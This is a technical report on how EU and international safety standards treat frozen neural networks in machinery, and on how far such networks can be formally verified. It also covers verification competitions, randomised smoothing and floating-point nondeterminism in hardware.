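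The AI entry doesn't describe a network that looks for people in camera images, so it isn't a general ban on neural networks. Developers may also use a technique that the standard does not recommend, if they can justify it to the assessor. Both entries concern systems that change how they respond while in service, so freezing a network avoids the objection, but the standard still contains no method for showing that the network is good enough. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), the technical report also known as TR 5469, notes that mature functional safety standards do not cover AI at all, and that some explicitly forbid it.

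IEC 61508 requires engineers to analyse the impact of every change to safety software and verify again whatever the change affects. After retraining, that could be the whole network. A manufacturer that never retrains avoids this work, and carmakers that never retrain avoid the same work under ISO 26262.

### Sorting AI by role and by method

TR 5469 tries to fill the gap by sorting uses of AI in two ways. One is the role the AI plays, which the report calls its usage level. For a driverless warehouse truck, the levels might look like this:

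| Usage level | Role of the AI | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Part of the safety system, and can make its decisions | A network triggers the emergency brake |
| A2 | Part of the safety system, but cannot make its decisions | A network checks the brake's sensors for faults |
| B1 | A development tool that can make decisions about the safety function | A tool writes the braking program |
| B2 | A development tool that cannot make such decisions | A tool suggests test cases |
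| C | Outside the safety function, but can affect it indirectly | A network steers the truck, so it influences how often the brake has to act |
| D | Outside the safety function, and unable to affect it | A network reads the labels on pallets |

The report also sorts AI technology into three classes by how far existing methods can assure it. Engineers can develop and review Class I technology under the existing functional safety standards. Those standards are not enough for Class II, but engineers can identify the properties the technology needs and find other methods to demonstrate them. For Class III, no known set of properties and methods would reduce the risk enough.

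A small frozen controller can reach Class I. Suppose a network sets the truck's braking force from its speed and the weight of its load, and each reading can take 1,000 values. That makes a million combinations, and a computer that runs the network 10,000 times a second can try them all in under two minutes. Engineers can then compare every output with the braking force calculated from physics. ISO/IEC similarly suggests that a model can be transparent and complete enough for functional safety where a known scientific relationship links its inputs to its outputs.

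The complete test depends on both freezing and determinism. If one weight changes, engineers have to run all million cases again. If the outputs vary between runs, a single pass through the cases doesn't settle what the truck will do. With both properties in place, the network is as good as a printed table of braking forces, and engineers can trust it at usage level A1. (They might reasonably ask why they don't just use the table.)

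A frozen language model gains much less. Llama 3.1, the model on the HC1 chip, has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, so there are more than 10^510 possible prompts of 100 tokens. No computer could test them all, and no physical law gives the right answers. If the model controlled braking, it would belong in Class III even with fixed weights.

The same language model could still be used in the warehouse at level C, turning spoken requests into destinations while a laser scanner and a conventional program stop the truck for people. If it only drafts the shift report, it is at level D. The truck's safety doesn't depend on the model in either use, so freezing the model adds little. A network that detects people in camera images falls between the controller and the language model, probably in Class II.

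The ISO/IEC report warns that if a model keeps improving by learning in service, its behaviour moves away from the "rigorously tested, ideally deterministic and repeatable behaviour" that engineers verified. "Ideally" is a weak word, but few standards documents name both determinism and repeatability as goals.

### The successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440

TR 5469 gives guidance but sets no requirements, according to Nemko Digital, part of a Norwegian testing company. Its successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, will have three parts, with the requirements in Part 1. Engineers are to use Part 1 together with existing functional safety standards, according to *Artificial intelligence*, a notice from the German standards body DIN. Part 1 covers AI within safety functions, conventional safety functions that guard AI-controlled equipment, and AI as a design tool. ISO/IEC registered it as a project on 6 May 2024,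 according to ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 1*.

Part 2 of the series, which specialists in AI and functional safety are writing together, gives guidance and considers how security threats can affect safety, according to BSI's *New Work Item Proposal*. It applies to every type of AI technology unless it specifies otherwise, whereas the aviation draft is limited to networks that don't adapt.

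ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3* consists of worked examples. It was still a committee draft when its comment period closed on 11 April 2026, and experts can still change a draft a great deal at that stage. Until the series is complete, a manufacturer that wants a certificate for a frozen network has to agree with its assessor, case by case, on what counts as enough evidence.

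### "Self-evolving behaviour" in the Machinery Regulation

Most makers of machinery in the European Union check their own products, sign a declaration and attach the CE mark. Annex I of the Machinery Regulation lists the exceptions. According to a European Parliament summary, manufacturers of six categories in Part A must involve a notified body, which is an independent assessor designated by a member state. Four of these categories are mechanical, such as lifts for servicing vehicles. The other two are safety components that have "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches" and ensure safety functions, and machinery with embedded systems that meet the same description.

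If the network is part of a truck, the notified body assesses only the embedded system and not the whole truck, according to the European Co-ordination of Notified Bodies for Machinery's *Horizontal Recommendation for Use Sheets (RfUs)* (2026), a set of agreed answers to common questions. A certificate lasts at most five years, so a manufacturer that sells the same network for longer has to return to the notified body even if the network is frozen.

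Article 3 of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), the Machinery Regulation, contains 38 definitions, but none for "self-evolving behaviour".

On the narrow reading, the phrase covers only systems that keep learning in service. This reading is more natural, because if every trained network were self-evolving, the lawmakers could have written just "using machine learning approaches". The drafting history also supports it. In 2021 the Commission proposed third-party assessment for all software ensuring safety functions, including AI systems, and the Parliament and the Council later adopted the narrower wording.

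Annex III, which contains the regulation's safety requirements, also supports the narrow reading. According to the text reproduced by IBF Solutions, a compliance software firm, the manufacturer's risk assessment has to include hazards that could arise during the machine's life as an "intended evolution" of its self-evolving behaviour. A frozen network has no intended evolution after sale, because the developer has already finished training it.

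The testing company Intertek (2025) reads the regulation broadly. It argues that coverage depends on what a system can do, not on when it learned, so a network that adapted during training is covered even if its weights are now fixed. Its list of affected systems includes those trained by reinforcement learning and then frozen. Intertek reasons that the unpredictability that worries regulators comes from the learned behaviour itself, which a frozen network still has.

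Intertek cites "expert interpretations" without naming any, and it sells the kind of assessment its reading would require. But the regulation gives its argument some support. A category with a serious potential risk belongs in Part A if, for example, harmonised standards do not cover the relevant requirements, or if the methods for assessing the risk of a new technology are uncertain. (A harmonised standard is a European standard that manufacturers can follow to be presumed compliant with the law.) Both conditions apply to a frozen person detector as well as to one that keeps learning.

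The narrow reading fits the law's wording better, but European courts also consider a law's purpose, and the broad reading addresses the danger better. A manufacturer therefore can't be sure which reading a court would adopt.

### What depends on the reading

A company might build a neural network into its own warehouse truck to process camera images and trigger the emergency brake. On the narrow reading, the company can certify the truck without a notified body if it freezes the network. On the broad reading, it needs a notified body even then, so freezing would rule out retraining without simplifying this step.

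The difference is smaller for a company that sells the detector as a separate safety component. Devices that detect people are already in Part B of Annex I, so a manufacturer can certify its own product only if it fully applies harmonised standards that cover all the relevant requirements. Otherwise it must use a notified body, as the European Commission's *10th meeting of the Commission Expert Group on Machinery* (2026) confirms. Participants at the meeting were concerned that existing standards cover AI only partly. So for now, this company probably needs a notified body even if its network is frozen and the narrow reading is right.

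The phrase also determines which safety requirements apply. According to Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety* (2026), makers of machinery with self-evolving behaviour must log its safety-related decisions and ensure that people can still intervene. Annex III also requires that the machine can be corrected at all times to keep it safe. On the broad reading, this requirement would be difficult to meet with hard-wired weights. The maker could argue that tightening a monitor or restricting where the truck drives counts as correcting the machine, but it would have to convince an assessor that such measures are enough.

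Under the narrow reading, a frozen network could escape the logging requirement. Ståhl and Romani (2026), in *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers*, illustrate the risk to workers with a forklift whose AI brake fails to recognise a colleague stepping out from behind some boxes. Because there is no record, nobody can find out whether the sensors or the training data were at fault. Deterministic inference would let engineers replay the accident, but only if a log had kept the camera images.

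Locking the weights gets some credit on either reading, because it helps manufacturers meet the regulation's requirement to protect safety-critical software and data against accidental or intentional corruption.

### The missing guidance

The Commission is preparing a guide to the regulation, and a group of experts is drafting the guide's chapter on AI. In November 2025 the group had 41 members and planned to produce draft texts by 12 January (Machinery Regulation Editorial Group, 2025). By April 2026 the members held such a "wide variety of positions" that their leader had written a base proposal for everyone to comment on (Machinery Regulation Editorial Group, *Status report following Editorial Group meeting on 09.04.2026*, 2026).

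On 5 November 2026 the Commission's expert group approved four chapters of the guide to the Machinery Regulation, on corruption of control systems, seat restraints, vibration and overhead power lines. It did not approve the AI chapter because the editors had not fully agreed on it, according to IBF Solutions' *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*. The Commission still planned to publish the whole guide by the end of the year, though the guide will not be binding.

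IBF Solutions reports that four European associations of machinery makers, covering construction equipment, machine tools, garden machinery and materials handling, have asked the EU to postpone the two machine-learning categories. A type-examination certificate issued under the previous law stays valid until it expires, but the product must still meet any new AI requirements that apply to it. The manufacturer can get a supplementary certificate that covers only those requirements.

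An amendment in July 2026 left the phrase unclear but changed the rules around it. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved machinery out of the group of products directly subject to the high-risk requirements of the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. The Commission must now write equivalent requirements into Annex III of the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. In the meantime, manufacturers may rely on harmonised standards made for the AI Act. Only one of these standards, on quality management, had appeared by October 2026, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025).

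Ståhl and Romani object that workers will have no guaranteed safeguards until 2028, because standards cannot create protections that are not in the law. EUROGIP is less alarmed. In *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230*, it describes the aim as reorganising the obligations, but agrees that the effect depends on what the Commission writes.

The gap could last beyond 2028 for frozen networks. AI in a product generally counts as high-risk only if it is a safety component or is itself the product, and if the law on that product also requires third-party assessment. On the narrow reading, the truck with the frozen camera network needs no such assessment, so the network would probably not be high-risk and the new requirements would not apply to it. A manufacturer could then avoid both third-party assessment and the AI requirements by freezing the weights. This is the largest credit that any of these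 rules might give for freezing. It is also the hardest to justify, because the manufacturer would not have to show that the network detects people any better.

### Changes after sale

Unlike aviation's draft standard, the AI Act allows a high-risk system to keep learning in service. The provider (the company that develops the system or puts it on the market) needs a new conformity assessment after a "substantial modification", which is a change that the provider did not foresee or plan in the initial assessment and that affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. For a system that keeps learning, changes that the provider determined in advance and described in the technical documentation are not substantial modifications.

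Suppose a neural network stops lift doors from closing on passengers. If the maker's original documents explain how it will retrain the network each year, which tests each version must pass and how far its behaviour may change, a new version within those limits needs no new assessment. A network with a good retraining plan therefore gets the same treatment as a frozen one. Writing the plan is hard because the maker has to predict the effects of retraining before it has the data. A new version that detects small children better but responds late to wheelchairs may fall outside the plan, and the maker has to test for this.

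These rules will apply to AI in regulated products such as lifts from 2 August 2028, and to the high-risk uses that the Act lists separately, such as some biometric systems, from 2 December 2027. The Omnibus postponed both dates, which were originally 2 August 2027 for products and 2 August 2026 for the listed uses.

A high-risk system already on the market when the rules start to apply is exempt unless its design changes significantly afterwards, although systems for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. The exemption depends on when the first unit of a type and model went on sale, so a lift maker that introduces a network in 2027 could keep selling the same model after August 2028 without meeting the new requirements. Because a significant redesign would end the exemption, the maker has a reason to keep the network frozen even when it knows how to improve it by retraining.

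Machinery law has its own definition of substantial modification. The manufacturer must not have foreseen or planned the change, and the change must create a new hazard or increase a risk. It must also require either new guards or protective devices that involve changing the existing safety control system, or measures to keep the machine stable or strong. If a truck maker plans from the start to send out retrained weights, those updates can fall outside this definition. If a warehouse owner installs another company's weights, the change is unplanned, and it may count as a substantial modification if the truck then needs an additional laser scanner.

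Even when an update is planned, if a notified body has certified the network, the truck maker must tell it about changes that may affect compliance, and the body decides whether the certificate still holds. Freezing the weights avoids that step, much as it avoids the checks that UN Regulation 156 requires on each new version for cars. In April 2026, the experts writing the Commission's guide were also working on substantial modification and reported slow progress.

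The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, has moved further from rewarding frozen networks. In a 2019 discussion paper, it noted that the machine-learning devices it had authorised typically used "locked" algorithms, which give the same result each time for the same input. (This definition conflates freezing with deterministic inference.) In 2022 Congress gave the agency explicit power to approve a change plan along with a device, and the FDA issued final guidance on such plans for AI in December 2024. In the plan, the manufacturer describes its intended changes, sets out the data, tests and pass marks for each, and assesses the risks. It can then release an update without applying again, provided the update follows the plan. Freezing a device still spares its maker the work of writing and following a plan, but it is no longer the only way to avoid repeated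 applications.

### Decisions that would settle the question

The Commission's AI chapter would help most in the short term. If it limited "self-evolving" to learning in service, few notified bodies would insist on assessing frozen networks. But the chapter could not bind courts. When the expert group discussed an ambiguity about seat belts in April 2026, member states warned that courts would follow the legal text whatever the guide recommended.

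The notified bodies could also agree among themselves on what the phrase means. They have already published two sheets on the machine-learning categories, one on how much of a machine to assess and one on what an assessor has to know about AI. The bodies approved both in June 2025 and the Commission's expert group endorsed them in November, so a third sheet with the definition might take less than a year. A single notified body's decision on a frozen person detector would be weaker evidence, since another body could decide differently, but if the reasons were published, manufacturers could at least cite or dispute them.

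More directly, the Commission can move a category from Part A to Part B of Annex I, or remove it, once the reasons for the stricter treatment no longer hold. If harmonised standards for AI in machinery appeared and the machine-learning categories moved to Part B, a manufacturer that applied those standards in full could certify its own product under either reading. The value of freezing would then depend on which evidence engineers could keep under the standards when the weights stay the same.

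## How large a frozen network can be formally verified

A formal proof would be the strongest evidence that engineers could keep while the weights stay the same, because it also covers inputs that nobody tested. Verifiers can already prove useful facts about small networks and narrow facts about some large ones. For a car's camera network, though, stating exactly what to prove may be a bigger obstacle than size, because nobody knows how to do that for a task like recognising pedestrians.

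### Bounds and splitting

An engineer gives the verifier a network *f*, a set of inputs *D* and a set of safe outputs *S*. The verifier checks whether *f*(*x*) lies in *S* for every *x* in *D*. Any input in *D* whose output lies outside *S* is a counterexample.

Many networks alternate weighted sums with a function called ReLU, which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero. A very small example has one input and two neurons:

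*y* = ReLU(*x*) + ReLU(−*x*).

Suppose *x* can take any value from −1 to 1, and *y* is safe if it does not exceed 1.5. The simplest form of bound propagation calculates a range for each neuron and then combines the ranges. Each neuron's output lies between 0 and 1, so the combined range for *y* is 0 to 2. That range includes unsafe values, so the method can't determine whether *y* is always safe. *y* actually stays between 0 and 1 because the two neurons are never positive together, but the method loses this connection by calculating each neuron's range separately.

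Splitting the inputs at zero recovers it. If *x* is between 0 and 1, the second neuron is zero and *y* lies between 0 and 1. If *x* is between −1 and 0, the first neuron is zero and *y* again lies between 0 and 1. Both halves are safe, so the claim is true. Verifiers repeat this procedure, called branch and bound, until they prove every part safe, find a counterexample or run out of time.

The best verifiers need fewer splits because they use sloping lines as bounds. Between −1 and 1, ReLU(*x*) never rises above the line (*x* + 1)/2, and ReLU(−*x*) never rises above (1 − *x*)/2. Adding the two lines gives *y* ≤ 1 without any split. But the lines can overestimate a neuron's value. At *x* = 0, the first line allows 0.5 although the true value is 0, and in a deep network such gaps build up from layer to layer.

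A neuron is undecided if its input could be either positive or negative. Splitting creates a separate case for each sign, so *k* undecided neurons can produce 2^*k* cases. Twenty can produce about a million cases, and 300 can produce about 2 × 10^90. Gokavarapu (2025), in *Incremental Certificate Learning for Hybrid Neural Network Verification*, calls this a "combinatorial explosion of activation patterns". In the worst case, a computer a thousand times faster can handle only ten more undecided neurons in the same time.

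The worst case is far from typical. The small network above has two undecided neurons and so up to four cases, but a single split settles both. In larger networks, the bounds often settle most neurons before any splitting, especially if the inputs can vary only a little.

### The verification competitions

Developers of verifiers have compared their tools every year since 2020 in a competition, VNN-COMP. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes the 2025 round, in which seven tools competed on 25 sets of problems. Each problem consists of a network, a property and a time limit, often a minute or two. The tools run on rented computers of equal cost. A tool earns 10 points for a correct proof or a valid counterexample, earns nothing if it runs out of time, and loses 150 points for a wrong answer.

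The table gives some results of the winner, a tool called α,β-CROWN.

| Networks | Weights | Input values | Problems solved, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controller for a small drone | 275 | 6 | 80 of 80 |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 5 | 186 of 186 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | 125 of 200 |
| Image classifiers with 100 classes | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 129 of 200 |
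| Database and video-streaming networks | 33,000 to 37 million | 1 to 308 | 194 of 194 |
| VGG16, an image classifier | 138 million | 150,528 | 18 of 18 |

"Solved" doesn't mean safe. Of the 186 collision-avoidance problems, α,β-CROWN proved 139 properties true and found counterexamples to the other 47.

The number of weights is a poor guide to difficulty. VGG16 has almost 2,000 times as many weights as the vision transformers, yet the tool solved all its problems. The properties for VGG16 start with a change to a single pixel of one picture. Such a change leaves all but three of the 150,528 input values fixed, so the verifier can simply calculate much of the network. (Other properties in the set let more pixels change, up to the whole picture.)

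In the vision transformer problems, every colour value in a picture may change by one step on a 256-level scale. A transformer also multiplies quantities that both depend on the input, and the products are hard to bound. If *a* lies between −1 and 1, then *a* × *a* lies between 0 and 1, but a verifier that treats the two factors separately gets a range from −1 to 1. The transformers in these problems had already been cut down to two or three layers, and they classify only about 60% of ordinary pictures correctly.

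Llama 3.1 8B, the language model on the HC1 chip, has 58 times as many weights as VGG16 and more than 100,000 times as many as these transformers. The second comparison is more relevant because Llama is also a transformer.

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports the latest results. The winner, again α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track. It again solved all 18 VGG16 problems, but only 123 of the 200 vision transformer problems, two fewer than the year before. Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200, which would be a breakthrough if correct, but it received ten penalties elsewhere in the main track for incorrect or unsupported answers. The transformer problems would rarely expose a false proof, because their designers had removed the images for which they could find a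 counterexample.

Researchers have also started using AI to build verifiers. A team at Stony Brook University made Vibecheck in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Vibecheck was the runner-up in 2026 and solved 3,108 problems without a penalty.

The overall success rate of 94% is a poor guide to how many real properties a verifier could prove, because people choose the problems. Some designers remove the easy ones, and a problem set enters the main track only if at least half the teams vote for it. One group published figures for complete test sets. It trained image classifiers to be easy to verify and ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 pictures per network, for up to 1,000 seconds each. The first network classified 84% of the pictures correctly, and for 66% of the pictures the tool could also prove that the answer stayed correct if every colour value changed by up to two steps.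 A wider network classified 85% correctly, but the tool ran out of time twice as often and certified only 60%. When the group allowed changes of up to eight steps, and trained networks to withstand them, accuracy fell to 57% and the certified share to about 35%.

### Mistakes by verifiers

How far a proof can be trusted depends on the program that found it. For the 2025 competition, the α,β-CROWN team designed 50 problems, each with a hidden counterexample, so that any claimed proof had to be false. NeuralSAT, which came second overall, reported 12 of the properties as true, and CORA, which came fourth, reported 18. In 2026 α,β-CROWN itself received a penalty on a new version of this test.

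An assessor could reasonably ask for a certificate, a proof record that a separate, much simpler program can check. For the two-neuron network, the two sloping lines and their sum would be enough. Gokavarapu proposes a verifier that records one at every step, and Ladner and colleagues say that the competition may eventually require certificates. Even a correct certificate usually assumes exact arithmetic, while a real processor rounds its results.

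### Language models

In the competition's language problems, the tools verify only a small classifier that runs on a language model's output. The language model turns each sentence into a list of numbers. The classifier, which has about 4,000 weights, then reads 30 numbers and decides, for example, whether a user is asking if the chatbot is a robot. The designers reworded each sentence in several ways, drew the smallest box around the resulting points, and asked whether the classifier gives the right answer everywhere in the box. In 2026 α,β-CROWN settled all 1,080 problems, with 418 proofs and 662 counterexamples. Some of those counterexamples may be harmless, because a point in the box need not correspond to any sentence.

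NeuralSAT's developers are working towards ZonoGPT, a method for verifying large GPT models. These models are hard to verify partly because of their size, and partly because they add each word fragment they produce to their own input, so a proof about a whole answer has to cover every way the answer could continue. Proving that answers are safe also requires someone to define a safe answer.

### Checking every case

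Engineers don't need bounds if a network has few enough input combinations to test them all, as with the warehouse truck's braking-force controller. Five inputs with 100 levels each give 10^10 combinations, which a computer can run in under three hours at a million per second. Images have far too many combinations to test this way. An 8-bit greyscale image of 32 by 32 pixels has 2^8192 possible versions, or about 10^2466.

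Researchers at the German Aerospace Center apply exhaustive checking to aircraft collision avoidance in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026). ACAS X, the newest family of collision-avoidance systems, chooses its advice from tables that originally take up hundreds of gigabytes. Even a heavily reduced table exceeds two gigabytes, while a current flight management computer has about half a gigabyte of memory. A neural network can imitate such a table in far less space but makes some mistakes.

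A Safety Net corrects these mistakes with a list. Engineers run the trained network at every point of the table's grid, compare its advice with the table's, and store the correct advice wherever the network is wrong. In flight, the software checks this short list first and uses the network only if it finds no entry. The combined system therefore agrees with the original table at every grid point, even if the network is bad and the list has to be longer.

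Christensen and colleagues tried this on simplified open-source versions of the horizontal and vertical systems. The best networks had three to five hidden layers of about 50 to 100 neurons and got at least 97% of the entries right. Including the list, the horizontal system shrank by a factor of almost 1,000 and the vertical one by more than ten. The tables for the full systems are up to 10,000 times larger than the simplified ones.

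This guarantee covers only the grid points, not the space between them. Designers could round each sensor reading to the nearest grid point, but they would then have to show that the advice is also right for the aircraft's true position. An earlier version of the method used formal verification to check 304,000 whole boxes of inputs, but only for aircraft at two fixed speeds and one value of the time to closest approach.

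A Safety Net depends heavily on both freezing and determinism. Retraining changes which inputs the network gets wrong, so engineers have to compile the list of mistakes again. The aircraft's processor also has to make the same mistakes as the computer that compiled the list. The method needs a complete table of correct answers before training begins. Collision avoidance has one because engineers can calculate good advice from the positions and speeds of two aircraft, but no such table exists for pedestrians.

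### Worst-case complexity

Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026), in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, note that verifying neural networks is an NP-complete problem. Roughly, a counterexample is easy to check, but finding one can be as hard as solving any other problem whose solutions are easy to check. The best-known NP-complete problem is 3-SAT, in which the solver must set true-or-false variables to satisfy a list of conditions, each on three variables. A method that could verify every network quickly could also solve every 3-SAT problem quickly. Most experts think that is impossible, but nobody has proved it.

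Researchers used to make a stronger assumption, the Exponential Time Hypothesis, that the time needed to solve the hardest 3-SAT puzzles grows exponentially with *n*. On 26 October 2026, OpenAI released a machine-checked refutation that its AI had found, as the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow reported in *The Exponential Time Refutation*. Anthropic also published its own refutation. Any lower bound on verification time that relied on the hypothesis is no longer supported. NP-completeness does not depend on the hypothesis, so it still holds.

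An engineer cannot tell from either fact whether a particular braking network can be verified. NP-completeness means some networks are probably hard to verify, but others can be easy, and an engineer can choose an easy one. One VNN-COMP test uses networks built from 3-SAT puzzles with up to 100 variables. A hundred true-or-false variables have about 10^30 combinations, yet four tools solved all 100 problems in the test in 2026.

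The refutation also may not make hard cases practical to solve. If a new method reduced the number of steps from 2^*n* to 2^(*n*/log₂ *n*), the growth would no longer be exponential, but a problem with a million variables would still take about 2^50,000 steps. A faster algorithm might eventually lead to better verifiers, but the evidence for that would be the problems those verifiers solved.

### The specification problem

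Even a verifier that could handle a network of any size couldn't prove that the network reports a pedestrian whenever a camera image shows one. The proof would need a formula that picks out exactly the images that show a pedestrian, and nobody can write that formula in terms of pixel values. If somebody could, a program that evaluated it could detect pedestrians without the network.

VNN-COMP's image problems mostly avoid this by starting from a picture that a person has already labelled. The property to be proved is that the network gives the same label to every picture in a small box around the original. If each of 3,072 colour values may stay the same, rise by one step or fall by one step, the box contains 3^3072 pictures, or about 10^1466, all of which look like the same photograph. A picture of the same pedestrian taken a second later lies outside the box, as does a picture of any other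 pedestrian. The proof covers only small disturbances to one known image, so it is useful against some attacks but provides almost no assurance about how the network will handle a person in a bulky costume.

Properties that describe the physical world are more useful, but so far they tend to cover only tiny changes. In one set of problems, a network recognises objects indoors while a robot's camera moves slightly. The designers' example is a movement of 0.00001 metres, which a warehouse truck travelling at 2 metres per second covers in five millionths of a second.

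Verification can find serious weaknesses even within small boxes of inputs. The 2025 competition included three traffic-sign recognition networks whose weights are mostly 1 or −1. Two of the three scored above 95% on German test images. α,β-CROWN found counterexamples for 43 of the 45 problems, which covered five sizes of disturbance, and proved none of them.

Another approach uses a second network, called a generator, to draw a camera view of a car ahead from five numbers, one for the distance and four for other variations in the scene. The verifier can check that an image network estimates the distance correctly for every combination of the five numbers within a small range. Since only five numbers vary, this is feasible for networks with up to 68 million weights. In 2025, three tools solved all 21 problems. But the proof covers only images that the generator can draw, so it doesn't cover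 snow if the generator never learned to draw it.

Specifications are easiest to write for networks that read physical quantities. Sasaki and colleagues describe a cruise control network with five layers of 20 neurons, which reads speeds and distances and chooses an acceleration every tenth of a second. In the test, the car ahead suddenly brakes. The property is that for the next five seconds the gap stays above

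*D* = 10 + 1.4*v*,

where *v* is the speed of the following car in metres per second and *D* is in metres. At 30 metres per second the gap has to stay above 52 metres. A verifier has to follow the network and the laws of motion through 50 decisions, for every starting position and speed in a small range, and its estimates can get looser with each decision.

The cruise-control proof is close to what a safety case needs because it concerns collisions rather than the label a network assigns to an input. But it assumes that the measured distances are correct. If a camera network supplies them and fails to detect the car ahead, the cruise control can behave exactly as proved and still cause a crash.

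### Guarantees from added noise

Randomised smoothing gives a weaker guarantee but works for networks of almost any size. The software makes many copies of an input, adds different random noise to each, runs the network on all of them and takes the most common answer. If *σ* is the standard deviation of the noise, and at least a share *p* of all possible noisy copies would get this answer, then after any change of length *r* to the input the share is still at least

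Φ(Φ⁻¹(*p*) − *r*/*σ*),

where Φ(*z*) is the share of a bell curve that lies less than *z* standard deviations above its centre. The answer keeps its majority as long as *r* is less than *σ*Φ⁻¹(*p*). The reason is that a small change to the input moves the cloud of noisy copies only slightly, so the old and new clouds mostly overlap.

With colour values on a scale from 0 to 1, noise of 0.25 and *p* = 0.99, the limit is about 0.58, and finding it doesn't require examining the inside of the network. In a 32 by 32 pixel colour picture, this limit allows every value to change by about 0.01 at once, or between two and three steps out of 256.

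This method makes the system slower and less accurate. To be 99.9% confident that *p* is at least 0.99, the software needs about 690 noisy runs that all agree. If each run takes 10 milliseconds and they happen one after another, a car moving at 30 metres per second would travel about 200 metres before the software had an answer. Parallel processors can greatly shorten this delay, but the noise still makes pictures harder to recognise. The guarantee also applies only to the system with added noise, not to the original network.

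When several outcomes are possible, averaging can also produce a prediction that matches none of them. Figueiredo, Mathiesen and colleagues (2026), in *Clustered Randomized Smoothing for Stochastic Prediction Functions*, give the example of an oncoming car that will either turn left at once or wait, where the average of the two predictions is a path the car would never take. Their method sorts the predictions into groups and smooths each group separately. On data from a driving simulator, it brought the predictions 27% closer to the true range of outcomes than the previous method did. In a test with a simulated drone, it cut collisions by 90%.

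Randomised smoothing gets its guarantee from random noise, which is hard to reconcile with the view that assurance rests on determinism. Engineers can fix the random seed so that they can replay each decision. However, an attacker who learns the seed could search for an input change that defeats those particular noise samples, and the guarantee does not rule that out. The method also does not solve the specification problem, because it protects only a small region around each input.

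### Proofs about the surrounding software

A network in a car depends on ordinary programs that prepare its input, run its calculations and monitor its output. People can write specifications for these programs, but proving them correct has taken a great deal of work. The proof for seL4, the core of an operating system, took 20 person-years.

AI is reducing the effort that formal verification requires. In October, Anthropic (2026) announced in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* that its model Claude had written machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries. In some cases Claude first had to repair bugs. One result shows that certain test programs can't crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size.

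The same approach could strengthen the runtime monitor on the warehouse truck. A proof could show that the monitor's program commands the brakes whenever an object is closer than the stopping distance, for every speed and scanner reading. This is a much stronger property than the absence of memory errors, so engineers would have to write the additional specification themselves. They would also have to show by other means that the scanner readings are right. But moving more of the safety argument from the network into such a program would reduce the need for a proof about the network.

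### The value of freezing for proofs

Freezing a network keeps a proof about it valid but doesn't make the proof easier to find. For small networks, freezing saves little verification time. In 2026, α,β-CROWN typically took about two seconds to check a collision-avoidance property, so after retraining it could recheck 186 of them in about six minutes, using the same specifications. The retrained network might fail some properties, which the manufacturer would want to know.

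Freezing a network is more useful when a proof takes days or weeks of computing, because a manufacturer that updates the network every month could never keep the proof current. Freezing doesn't have this benefit for a network that no verifier can handle, such as a large language model today, because it has no proof to preserve.

Better results for transformers would show whether the middle group is growing. Results on VNN-COMP's vision transformer problems have hardly improved in two years, though short time limits may be part of the reason. The organisers are considering problems designed to track progress from year to year. A useful set would include ordinary, unselected pictures, camera movements of centimetres instead of hundredths of a millimetre, and a network that is sold commercially. A verifier that solved most of these problems and produced certificates would remove much of the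 objection about size.

The specification problem needs a different experiment. Researchers could take several pedestrian detectors that have the same test accuracy but differ in the share of images certified against small disturbances, and count how many people each one misses in new road recordings. If the detectors with more certified images missed fewer people, the proofs would be evidence of safety in traffic, and a carmaker would have a reason to freeze a well-certified network. If there were no difference, an assessor should treat the proofs as evidence of protection against image tampering and very little else.

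## Whether hardware repeats its results, and what proofs need

Verification tools usually treat arithmetic as exact, but real chips round their results, and the rounding can vary even when the weights stay the same. Engineers can prevent this variation, though doing so usually makes the network run more slowly. But a proof holds on a real chip only if it also accounts for how that chip rounds, and makers of graphics processors (GPUs) disclose little about this.

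### Why the same weights give different results

Most networks run in floating point, a binary form of scientific notation with a fixed number of significant digits. Single precision keeps 24 binary digits. It can represent every whole number up to 2^24 (about 16.8 million), but just above that only every second one. If a processor adds 1 to 2^24, the exact answer falls between two representable numbers, and the processor rounds it back down to 2^24. Working from left to right, it therefore gets

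2^24 + 1 − 2^24 = 0, but 2^24 − 2^24 + 1 = 1.

A neural network's computation consists largely of long sums, and a parallel processor may divide each sum among its cores. Two cores might compute (*a* + *b*) + (*c* + *d*), while a single core would compute ((*a* + *b*) + *c*) + *d*. These are mathematically equal, but rounding can make their last digits differ. If each core adds its part to a shared total as soon as it finishes, the order of addition depends on the cores' timing, and the result can change from run to run.

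Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) shows that language models usually give varying answers because the size of the batch, the group of requests that a server processes together, changes. The software may split each sum across several cores to keep them busy when the batch is small, but give each core whole sums when it is large. The order of the additions behind one person's answer therefore depends on how many other people are using the server. Running a trained language model rarely involves the race between cores that is often given as the explanation, and a GPU that repeats the same multiplication 1,000 times gets the same bits every time.

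A car's computer has no other users, but its batch can still change. Suppose it processes images from six cameras together. If one camera fails and the software sends only five images, the chip may add the numbers for those five in a different order, which may slightly change the score of an obstacle seen by a working camera. Engineers can avoid this by sending a blank image in place of the missing one.

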